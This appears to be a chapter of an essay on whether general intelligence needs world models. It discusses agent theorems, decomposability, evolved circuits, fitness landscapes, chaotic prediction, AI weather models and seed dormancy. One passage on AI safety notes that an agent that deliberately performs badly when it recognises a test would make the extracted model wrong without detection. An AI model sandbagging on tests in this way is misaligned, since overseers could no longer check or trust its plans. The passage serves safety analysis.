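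One reply is that no real agent could store such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that can pursue all of them surely works out its answers from something more compact. This is a good argument about fully general agents, but it doesn't follow from the proof, which needs only the bets, and a table for those could be quite small. To find out whether a particular agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it and alter what they find, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network.

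The recovered model is still more than an observer's interpretation. Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that a person whose choices are consistent enough can be described as maximising something given certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues instead recover the environment's true probabilities, within the stated error, so a general agent in an environment with very different probabilities would need a different policy.

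### Limits and consequences for AI

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which would be misleading as a claim about training methods. An agent could learn without an explicit model, as the Sokoban networks did, but if training made it general, its policy would contain a model. The theorem doesn't settle whether it is easier to build an explicit model or to let one emerge.

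They also see a use for the result in AI safety. Many safety proposals depend on an accurate model of the agent's environment, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. Capable agents may soon act in environments that their supervisors don't understand well enough to model. If the agent's policy contains a model, supervisors could extract it and use it to check the agent's plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is when supervisors would need it most.

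The method is hard to apply to large environments because it recovers one probability at a time, and even the experiment's 20-state environment has 2,000 of them. Richens and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop methods that work at a larger scale. The errors for rare events are a particular problem for safety because disasters are usually rare. The method also relies on the agent doing its best at each bet. If an agent deliberately chose badly when it recognised a test, the recovered model would be wrong, and the tester could not use the theorem to detect the error.

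The theorem also limits how capable an agent can be. An agent that does well on long tasks must contain an accurate model, so learning to do those tasks is at least as hard as learning how the environment works. Designing an agent without an explicit model doesn't avoid this difficulty. If nobody can learn the environment's dynamics in advance, no agent can be guaranteed to do well on long, unfamiliar tasks. An agent in that environment has to learn while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds.

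## Complex systems that cannot be split into parts

An agent that can't learn how a whole environment works all at once may still learn it piece by piece. *Decomposition* means understanding or solving a whole by working on its parts separately and combining the results. A mechanic whose car won't start can test the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump one at a time. A counsellor can't treat a quarrelling couple this way, because each partner's behaviour depends on the other's.

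Premise 4 of Arjonilla and Kobayashi's argument is that planning and reasoning require problems that can be split into parts, like the mechanic's, while evolution does not. Whether this gives evolution an advantage depends on how common problems like the counsellor's are, whether models need separable parts, and whether blind search works any better on problems without such parts.

### Simon's watchmakers

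Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems usually have separable parts. He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in ways that aren't simple. Even someone who knows the parts and the laws they follow has trouble working out what the whole will do.

Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the assembly he is working on falls to pieces. Tempus puts all 1,000 parts together as a single assembly. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but each has only ten pieces.

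Suppose the chance of an interruption at each step is $p = 0.01$. Hora finishes an assembly without interruption 90% of the time, while Tempus manages it about 43 times in a million. To complete $k$ pieces, a watchmaker must complete $k-1$ and then add one more, and on average he has to do all this $1/(1-p)$ times. The expected number of steps is therefore

$$S_k = \frac{S_{k-1}+1}{1-p} = \frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

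With $k = 1{,}000$, this gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus. For Hora it gives 10.57 steps per assembly, or about 1,174 per watch, so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon put the ratio at 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in his *Suggestions for classroom discussion* of the paper, explains that Simon counted the work lost per interruption when he should have counted the work lost per assembly.

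Simon concluded that hierarchies, systems made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, are the complex forms that "have the time to evolve". He warned against taking the numbers in his watchmaker parable seriously. A more basic weakness is that organisms reproduce as wholes, and evolution mostly alters parts they already have instead of adding finished ones. The parable is good support for the claim that intermediate forms must be able to survive, but weaker support for the claim that an organism's parts are separable. The digital organisms also suggest the first claim, since they evolved a complex function only when simpler ones earned rewards.

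### Nearly decomposable systems

Few natural systems have parts that don't affect each other at all, so Simon defined a weaker property. In a *nearly decomposable* system, interactions within each subsystem are strong, and interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregate quantities, such as their averages.

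Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will even out within a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Once the temperature within each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures throughout the building.

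This saves a modeller a lot of work. If there are ten rooms of ten cubicles, and heat can pass between any two cubicles, the modeller has 4,950 pairs to consider. Treating each room separately and then comparing room averages reduces this to 495 pairs.

Simon believed that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, but he saw that they might seem more common than they are, because people may largely fail to notice or understand any important systems that are complex without being hierarchical. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of the paper, calls Simon's belief "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and hard to predict. Suppose a sprinkler system floods Simon's building if any cubicle reaches 70 degrees. The average temperature of each room is then not enough to predict a flood, because one hot cubicle can flood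 the whole building.

### How decomposition fails

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He calls this *aggregativity*, and Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, gives four conditions for it:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, leaves the property of the whole unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not its character.
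- Taking the system apart and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder each other, so their contributions add up.

The weight of a bag of flour meets all four conditions, but the danger of a cupboard of cleaning products does not, because bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas when they mix. Feedback also makes a system hard to study in parts. A biologist who studies foxes with a fixed supply of rabbits won't discover that the two populations can rise and fall in cycles, because the cycles come from each population's effect on the other.

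A part's behaviour can also depend on its context. In 1996, Daniel Minor and Peter Kim designed a sequence of 11 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and put it in two places in the same protein. It folded into a helix in one place and a flat strand in the other, so its shape in each place could not be predicted from the sequence alone.

The biologist Richard Levins thought such difficulties were typical of living things. An engineer can learn what each component of a radio does by testing it on a bench. But Wimsatt quotes Levins as saying that when subsystems have evolved together, it may be hard even to decide what the subsystems are. Simon, by contrast, expected evolution to favour separable parts.

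Wimsatt suggests that researchers may need several complementary ways of dividing an evolved system. For example, an anatomist divides the body into organs, while an immunologist follows cells that travel through all of them. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) distinguishes decomposition, which separates a system's components and functions, from *localization*, which assigns each function to a particular structure. A small firm may have distinct jobs, such as selling and hiring, without a department for either. Bechtel and Richardson regard both strategies as useful but fallible, because they rely on assumptions about how nature is organised that aren't always true.

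### Understanding by parts and modelling by parts

Premise 4 conflates the claim that people understand things by splitting them into parts with the claim that every model must split what it models into parts. The first claim is largely true, especially of deliberate reasoning. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they generally have to work through a large problem in pieces.

The second claim is false. A doctor who expects a patient to recover within a week because 50 similar patients did is using a model, perhaps a crude one, of how the whole patient will change, without dividing him into organs.

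Learned models can be far more accurate than this. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other and hold the shape together, so nobody can reliably predict the shape by folding short pieces separately and joining them. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold predicted most of the test proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Its designers trained it on known structures and gave it the sequences of related proteins, without telling it how to divide a protein into parts that could be solved separately.

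The network may have developed its own divisions, and it learned from well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures. It is therefore evidence that a model can predict a strongly interacting whole when there are many examples to learn from, but not that such a model is easy to find when there are few.

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, explain what a learner gains and loses by decomposition. They consider an agent searching for the shortest program that reproduces its observations. There are $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the search.

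As a toy example, suppose that an agent has pictures of three houses in the same street. Each picture takes 20 bits to describe, but 10 of those bits describe the street and are the same every time. The agent can look for its model in two ways:

| | Total description | Programs to try |
|---|---|---|
| One program for all three pictures | 10 + 3 × 10 = 40 bits | $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion |
| A separate program for each picture | 3 × 20 = 60 bits | $3 \times 2^{20}$, about 3.1 million |

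Decomposition cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 350,000, but the resulting description is 50% longer because it repeats the street. Potapov and Rodionov propose storing the shared information once, as a representation, and using it to describe each picture. The agent could try all 1,024 possible streets and, for each one, look for the three houses separately. This also takes about 3.1 million attempts, but it finds the 40-bit description. In practice, the separate descriptions usually still share some information, and an agent that builds its model one level at a time can miss the best overall model.

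Simon's example of a safe shows how much decomposition can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief would have to try 50 billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, she needs only about 500 tries. The same combination opens the safe with or without the clicks. Decomposition therefore makes a solution or a model quicker to find, but a model found in some other way doesn't need to have separable parts.

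### Whether complex systems are beyond all models

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a much stronger claim than premise 4. They argue that no adequate model of a complex system can be found at all, with or without decomposition, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible:

1. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
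2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. No computer program can therefore reproduce the behaviour that these systems produce.

Their formal argument for the third step concerns *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history is the same as the average over many possible histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with £1, and each round multiplies her money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all possible players grows by 5% per round, reaching about £130 after 100 rounds. But a player who wins half of her rounds ends up with about half a penny. The average is so much higher because a few extremely lucky players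 account for most of it.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings aren't ergodic either. If they're right, the situations a machine encounters in use will always differ from those in its training data, so low training error doesn't guarantee that it will do well later.

However, the gamble is easy to model. The two multipliers and their probabilities describe it completely, and anyone who knows them can work out that most players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion therefore needs more than a lack of ergodicity. It also depends on the claim that real complex systems have too few recurring patterns to learn from.

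Landgrebe and Smith consider three replies. One relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They answer that these theorems don't show whether training will find the right network, and that the theorems assume a fixed function, while the world keeps changing. This is a good answer, because a network's capacity to represent a solution doesn't help if the learner has no way to find it.

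Another reply is that the brain is a physical system, and that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed this principle in 1985, and it is still a conjecture. Even if it is true, a programmer simulating a brain would need to know the initial state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a simulation nobody can set up is little help to an engineer. But the reply counts against calling artificial general intelligence impossible in principle.

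The third reply is that language models' scores on tests of reasoning and programming are rising. Landgrebe and Smith object that some of these tests are badly flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. But OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model often failed, so the figure doesn't describe the whole test. Tests that reject correct solutions also lower a model's score. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models have also improved on tests that are harder to memorise, and that flawed tests don't prove their own thesis.

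A bigger difficulty is that a partial model can do a lot. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that the way people behave in dialogue cannot be modeled mathematically. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and Landgrebe and Smith describe them as partial models that get syntax mostly right. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's partial emulation of a person to a weather forecast. But a weather forecast is very useful to a sailor. An agent doesn't have to reproduce everything about a human being to reach goals across a wide range of tasks, so general intelligence may be possible even if a complete model of a person isn't.

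Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation. Since a brain doesn't contain a complete model of the world either, general intelligence can't require one. They could reply that a computer, unlike a brain, has to execute a model. But a program can search for solutions by testing candidates in the real world, and then its programmer only has to specify how to vary and select the candidates.

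Landgrebe and Smith agree with Arjonilla and Kobayashi that models fail on complex systems. But Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines can't be generally intelligent, while Arjonilla and Kobayashi conclude that intelligence must be possible without models. The second conclusion gets some support from an experiment in which a computer found a circuit that nobody could have modelled in full.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

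*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the tone-detecting circuit in detail. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that a computer can reconfigure. Evolution could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

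The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long, so the cells had to interact in a way that kept track of much longer intervals.

Thompson started with 50 random strings and tested each one on the real chip. A circuit's score depended on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. He copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 from high-scoring parents by recombination and mutation, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

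At first, no circuit could do the task. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, including the ones with no wired connection to the output. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

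To design this circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions among all its pieces of metal and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts can affect each other, but evolution had no such restrictions. The circuit is probably the best evidence for premise 4.

The circuit was closely fitted to the conditions in which it evolved. When Thompson moved it to a different region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson did not report testing the circuit on a second chip, although popular accounts often say that it failed on other chips. The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but became less reliable outside that range.

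The experiment also depended on a carefully chosen score. Earlier runs, in which Thompson checked only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed. Without a correction to the scoring formula, useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output formed a local optimum that the population couldn't escape. Evolution didn't need separable parts, but it did need small changes to bring small improvements, which strong interactions between parts can prevent.

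### Landscapes with interacting genes

Biologists call it *epistasis* when the effect of one gene depends on which other genes are present. In *The Origins of Order*, a book from 1993, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied its consequences with a family of artificial landscapes. A genotype has $N$ genes with two possible versions each, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and those of $K$ other genes:

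$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\left(g_i;\, g_{i_1}, \dots, g_{i_K}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the version of gene $i$, and $g_{i_1}, \dots, g_{i_K}$ are the versions of the genes that affect it. Kauffman drew each possible value of $f_i$ at random between 0 and 1. He could set how strongly the genes interacted by changing $K$.

If $K = 0$, every gene has one version that is better whatever the other genes are. The landscape then has a single peak, like the smooth hill in the bit-string examples, and a search that changes one gene at a time can climb to it from anywhere.

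If $K = N-1$, every gene affects the contribution of every other gene. Changing one gene replaces all $N$ contributions with new random values, so a genotype's fitness gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours. A genotype is a local peak if it is fitter than all $N$ of its neighbours. Since each of these $N+1$ genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, the probability of this is $1/(N+1)$. There are $2^N$ genotypes, so the expected number of local peaks is

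$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}$$

For $N = 20$ this is 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000 local peaks. A search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck on one of them. From a genotype of average fitness, about ten of the 20 neighbours are fitter. Each step up roughly halves that number, so after four or five steps there are usually no fitter neighbours left.

With full interaction, the peaks also get lower as the number of genes grows. A typical local peak has a fitness of about 0.62 for 20 genes but about 0.53 for 1,000, hardly better than the average genotype's 0.5. Without interaction, the single peak stays at about 0.67 for any number of genes. But Kauffman found that searches reached slightly higher peaks when each gene depended on a few others than when the genes were independent.

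Epistasis restricts real evolution too. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene that together increase resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000 times. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In 102 of these orders, at least one mutation doesn't increase resistance when it occurs, so natural selection for resistance can't favour that step. Selection can favour every step in the other 18, so epistasis makes the search harder but not impossible.

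These results undermine the contrast between evolution and thought in premise 4. A blind search can run without a description of a system's parts, but it works badly if changing one part disrupts all the others. A person who knew only the scores of the genotypes she had tried would get stuck in the same way. Thompson's circuit shows the advantage of testing real objects over relying on an incomplete model, but engineers can also test real objects, and they can use a model to choose which ones to test.

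### How evolution produces modules

Evolution can also make a system easier to change by dividing it into *modules*, groups of parts with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the system. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon investigated when this happens by evolving simulated logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to report whether the first two inputs differed *and* the last two differed. Another goal was the same, but with *or* in place of *and*.

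When Kashtan and Alon kept a single goal, the evolved circuits were usually tangled. When they switched between the two goals every 20 generations, evolution produced circuits with one module for each pair of inputs and a third that combined the results. After a switch, mutations had to change only the third module, and the population adapted within a few generations. Switching between goals that had no subproblems in common didn't have this effect.

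Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013) that modules can evolve even when goals don't change. They evolved neural networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of a small grid of pixels. Some runs selected only for performance, while others also favoured networks with fewer or shorter connections, much as an animal benefits from a brain that takes less energy to build and run. The networks selected for fewer or shorter connections became much more modular, often with separate modules for the left and right sides. They also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task. A penalty on connections had a similar benefit in the simulated gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues.

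Both experiments used problems that divide neatly into two halves, so they don't show that modules would evolve for a problem without that structure. But they do suggest that separable parts are useful to evolution as well as to people, particularly when an old solution has to serve a new purpose. Thompson's circuit evolved for a single task with no penalty for connections. Kashtan and Alon's circuits and Clune and colleagues' networks also tended to become tangled under those conditions. Thompson's circuit told its two tones apart perfectly, but an engineer who wanted to add a third would have had no obvious part to change.

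## Chaotic systems and the limits of prediction

Premise 4 covers chaotic systems as well as complex ones, but chaos is a different difficulty. A mechanical clock has many interacting parts and is easy to predict. By contrast, the best-known chaotic system has only three variables, and we know exactly how they change. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a very simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

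$$\dot{x} = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The variable $x$ describes how fast the fluid circulates and in which direction, while $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences. The equations contain no randomness, so two copies of the system that start in exactly the same state will always match. But if they start in slightly different states, the difference grows until the fluid may be turning clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other.

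### The prediction horizon

While the gap between the two copies is small, it grows exponentially on average. If it starts at $\delta_0$, then after time $t$ it is about

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which two nearly identical states of a system move apart. In a chaotic system it is positive. A forecast has to start from a measured state, and the measurement error grows in the same way even if the forecaster has perfect equations. If she can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, her forecast is useful until $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Solving for $T$ gives the prediction horizon:

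$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The Lorenz system's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906. With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 1, the prediction horizon is about 15 time units. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely adds only about 8 more. By contrast, the error of a clock that gains a second a day grows steadily, so a clock a thousand times more accurate takes a thousand times as long to be a minute fast.

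Researchers often measure horizons in *Lyapunov times*. One Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time it takes the error to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Each extra decimal digit of precision in the starting state adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times to the horizon of any chaotic system.

The horizon limits forecasts of particular states, but not of long-run statistics. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, because Lorenz's equations are symmetric, the fluid turns each way half the time in the long run.

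### How close learned models come

Premise 4 would have more support if learned models fell far short of this horizon. Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, tested one on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular patterns such as the flickering edge of a flame. They used reservoir computing, which leaves a network's internal connections random and trains only its output. The forecasts were accurate for about 8 Lyapunov times. The true equation, run from the same slightly wrong starting state, stayed accurate only a little longer. They call the method "model-free" because they didn't give the network the equation, but the trained network is itself a predictive model.

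They also divided the problem among 64 networks. Each network forecast 8 of the 512 points along the line, using information from those points and the six nearest on each side. This worked because each point directly affects only its neighbours, so a system can be chaotic and still be decomposable.

Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, found that earlier learned models had predicted the Lorenz system for at most 13 Lyapunov times. Their method fits polynomials to past observations and does the arithmetic to more than 150 digits. With observations rounded to about 15 digits, the usual precision on a computer, it reached 36 Lyapunov times. A solver that used the true equations and started from an equally rounded state reached 35. With rounding to about seven digits, both methods reached about 16.

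The horizon formula gives nearly the same figures, 35 and 15, from the rounding errors alone. The learned model had therefore reached the horizon but not extended it. With far more precise observations, its forecasts reached 105 Lyapunov times, and Schötz and Boers conclude that chaotic systems are in principle predictable over any length of time. In practice, a forecast of 100 Lyapunov times needs a starting state accurate to about 43 digits, and no instrument is that precise.

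Models that have to forecast an unfamiliar system from a short recording do less well. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tests two on a simulated food chain. Panda, a model trained on many chaotic systems, was accurate for several cycles and then became inaccurate. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, had limited accuracy even over short periods. *Context parroting* (2025) reports that a much simpler method beats such models. The method finds an earlier stretch of the recording that resembles the most recent data and copies what came next.

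Some models are designed to reproduce a chaotic system's long-run statistics rather than predict its exact state. *ChaosNexus* (2025) adds a training term that keeps long forecasts close to the system's overall pattern of behaviour, even after they no longer match its exact state. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) introduces DynaMix, which reproduces the long-run statistics of new systems without retraining.

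### Weather forecasts

Forecasting by copying what followed a similar past state works for the Lorenz system because its three variables soon return to nearly the same values, but the atmosphere hardly ever returns to nearly the same state. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting the weather this way would require about $10^{30}$ years of records. AI weather models learn from only about 40 years, yet they outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. One that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained made skilful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for about nine days.

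Meteorologists expect small errors in a forecast to grow faster than large ones, because gusts and clouds change much more quickly than storms. If halving the initial error extends a forecast by four days the first time, two days the second, one day the third, and so on, the total extension can never exceed eight days, however precise the measurements become. This limit is stricter than the one given by the horizon formula, which assumes a constant $\lambda$. Physics-based models show this faster growth of small errors, which researchers call the "real" butterfly effect, but in AI models small errors grow at the same rate as larger ones.

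Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leaves out small, fast changes. They tested this on a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables forecast them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on the full data. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true one. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors.

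They found a similar pattern in four versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the hourly version did so for only 2.0. This may be partly because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. The simulated system is better evidence, because omitting the fast variables improved forecasts even when the time step stayed the same. A model can therefore predict what matters further ahead by leaving out some of the detail.

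Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges this limit using GraphCast, another AI weather model. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting states of forecasts for 2020 to make the forecasts match the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts that they adjusted over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

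Vonich and Hakim adjusted each starting state using the weather that GraphCast then had to reproduce. A starting state contains less than 2% as many numbers as that month of weather, so it couldn't simply store the weather. But the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's faults. They reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, while the same starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by only 21%. The experiment doesn't establish how far ahead the atmosphere is predictable, and nobody can yet find such starting states before the weather has happened.

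### Acting without a long forecast

Many goals don't need a long forecast. Someone balancing a broom on her palm can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but she can keep it upright by watching it and moving her hand. The same approach works in the Lorenz system, where errors grow by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit. An agent that measures the state to within a millionth after every unit can keep its forecasts between measurements accurate to about 2.5 millionths indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues could also restart their networks from ten steps of fresh measurements, without retraining them.

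Small corrections can even make a chaotic system behave regularly. The mathematician John von Neumann had hoped to control unstable motion with small, well-placed pushes. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in his 1985 Gifford Lectures, because a small disturbance to a chaotic motion leads only to another chaotic motion. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that a controller can overcome this problem.

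A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. These orbits are unstable, so it soon drifts away from each one, but it keeps coming back near them. The controller uses this as follows:

1. It waits until the system comes close to the orbit it wants.
2. It makes a small change to one of the system's settings, which pushes the system back towards the orbit.
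3. It measures the state again on each pass and makes a new correction.

A standard model of an animal population makes this easy to calculate. If $x_n$ is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, next year's is

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

When the growth setting $r$ is 3.9, the population changes chaotically from year to year. It would stay at $x^* = 1 - 1/r \approx 0.744$ if it started exactly there, but a small deviation $d_n$ from this value becomes about $-1.9\,d_n$ the next year. Changing $r$ by a small amount $u_n$ also shifts next year's population by about $0.19\,u_n$, so

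$$d_{n+1} \approx -1.9\,d_n + 0.19\,u_n$$

Setting $u_n = 10\,d_n$ makes the two terms cancel. If the population is 0.001 too high, raising $r$ from 3.90 to 3.91 brings the next value to within about 0.00001 of the target, compared with 0.0019 without the correction. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016) applies the same method to a similar population model and finds that control begins only after a delay, because the population must first come near the target.

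This controller needs only the numbers 1.9 and 0.19, which describe what happens close to the target over one year. More generally, as *Fuzzy Control of Chaos* explains, the method uses a local model, a linear approximation around the chosen orbit. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that chaos even helps, because a chaotic system offers many different orbits, whereas small changes to a system with a stable orbit can alter that orbit only slightly. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft near a point that orbits the earth 60 degrees behind the moon. The method requires an adjustable setting and enough time to wait, so it doesn't give us von Neumann's control of the weather.

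A searcher could find a good controller without a model by trying different multipliers, because any rule that changes $r$ by between about 5 and 15 times the deviation will keep the population near its target. But trial and error can't produce a long plan that works without feedback. A list of yearly changes to $r$ that holds the population steady in one trial will fail within about 20 years in another trial that starts a millionth away. Chaos is a problem for long plans made in advance, whether they come from a model or from trial and error.

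### Seeds that spread their risk

A plant can't correct its course in the same way, because a seed that has germinated can't become dormant again if the rain fails. Instead, in many desert annuals, some seeds germinate each year and others stay dormant in the soil. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, a strategy that reduces the variation in reproductive success but also lowers its average.

Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, describe a classic model of seed dormancy by the biologist Dan Cohen. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates produces four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction $q$ of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by $1-q+4q = 1+3q$ in a good year and by $1-q$ in a bad year. About half the years in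 a long period are good, so the long-run growth factor per year is

$$\sqrt{(1+3q)(1-q)}$$

This is highest when $q$ is one third:

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| One half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 (extinct after one bad year) |

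Full germination has the best average because a few lucky populations grow enormously, just as a few lucky players raise the average in Peters's gamble. A population that germinates all its seeds has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten years.

The plants can multiply by 1.15 a year without predicting which years will be good. A plant that could predict this perfectly would germinate only in good years and double its seeds every year. After ten years it would have about 1,000 seeds for each one it started with, compared with about four for the bet-hedger. Even a cue that was right nine times in ten would let the plant multiply by about 1.6 a year.

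This advantage persists when the environment is chaotic. Suppose the weather follows the population equation with $r = 4$, and a year is good whenever $x$ is above one half. Good and bad years are then as random as tosses of a fair coin to a plant that can't sense $x$, so it can do no better than germinate a third of its seeds. But a forecaster who knows the equation and has measured $x$ to within a millionth could correctly predict nearly all of the next 15 years. If she measured $x$ again every year, she could keep predicting indefinitely.

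### What selection needs from its environment

Selection can produce a germination fraction of one third without calculating it, but only if the population experiences enough good and bad years. In a good year, plants whose seeds all germinate multiply fourfold, while bet-hedgers only double. Ten good years in a row therefore multiply the ratio of full germinators to bet-hedgers by 1,024. If the last bet-hedger disappears during such a run, the next bad year kills the whole population. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* argues that a population's survival depends on the variability of its growth as well as its long-run growth rate.

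Fieldwork suggests that plants do hedge in this way. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* describes a finding by Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable that desert annuals whose success after germination varies more from year to year keep more of their seeds in the soil. The paper adds that the cause could run the other way. A large store of dormant seeds protects a species in bad years, so traits that make its success more variable could spread more easily.

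Selection can also use patterns in time. Law and Xue simulated an environment in which good and bad years each came in runs of about five. The best strategy depended on a seed's age, because a seed that stayed dormant for about as long as a bad spell could wait it out. The population grew faster when seeds could respond to more differences in age, up to about the usual length of a bad spell. When each year was independent of the last, responding to age gave no advantage.

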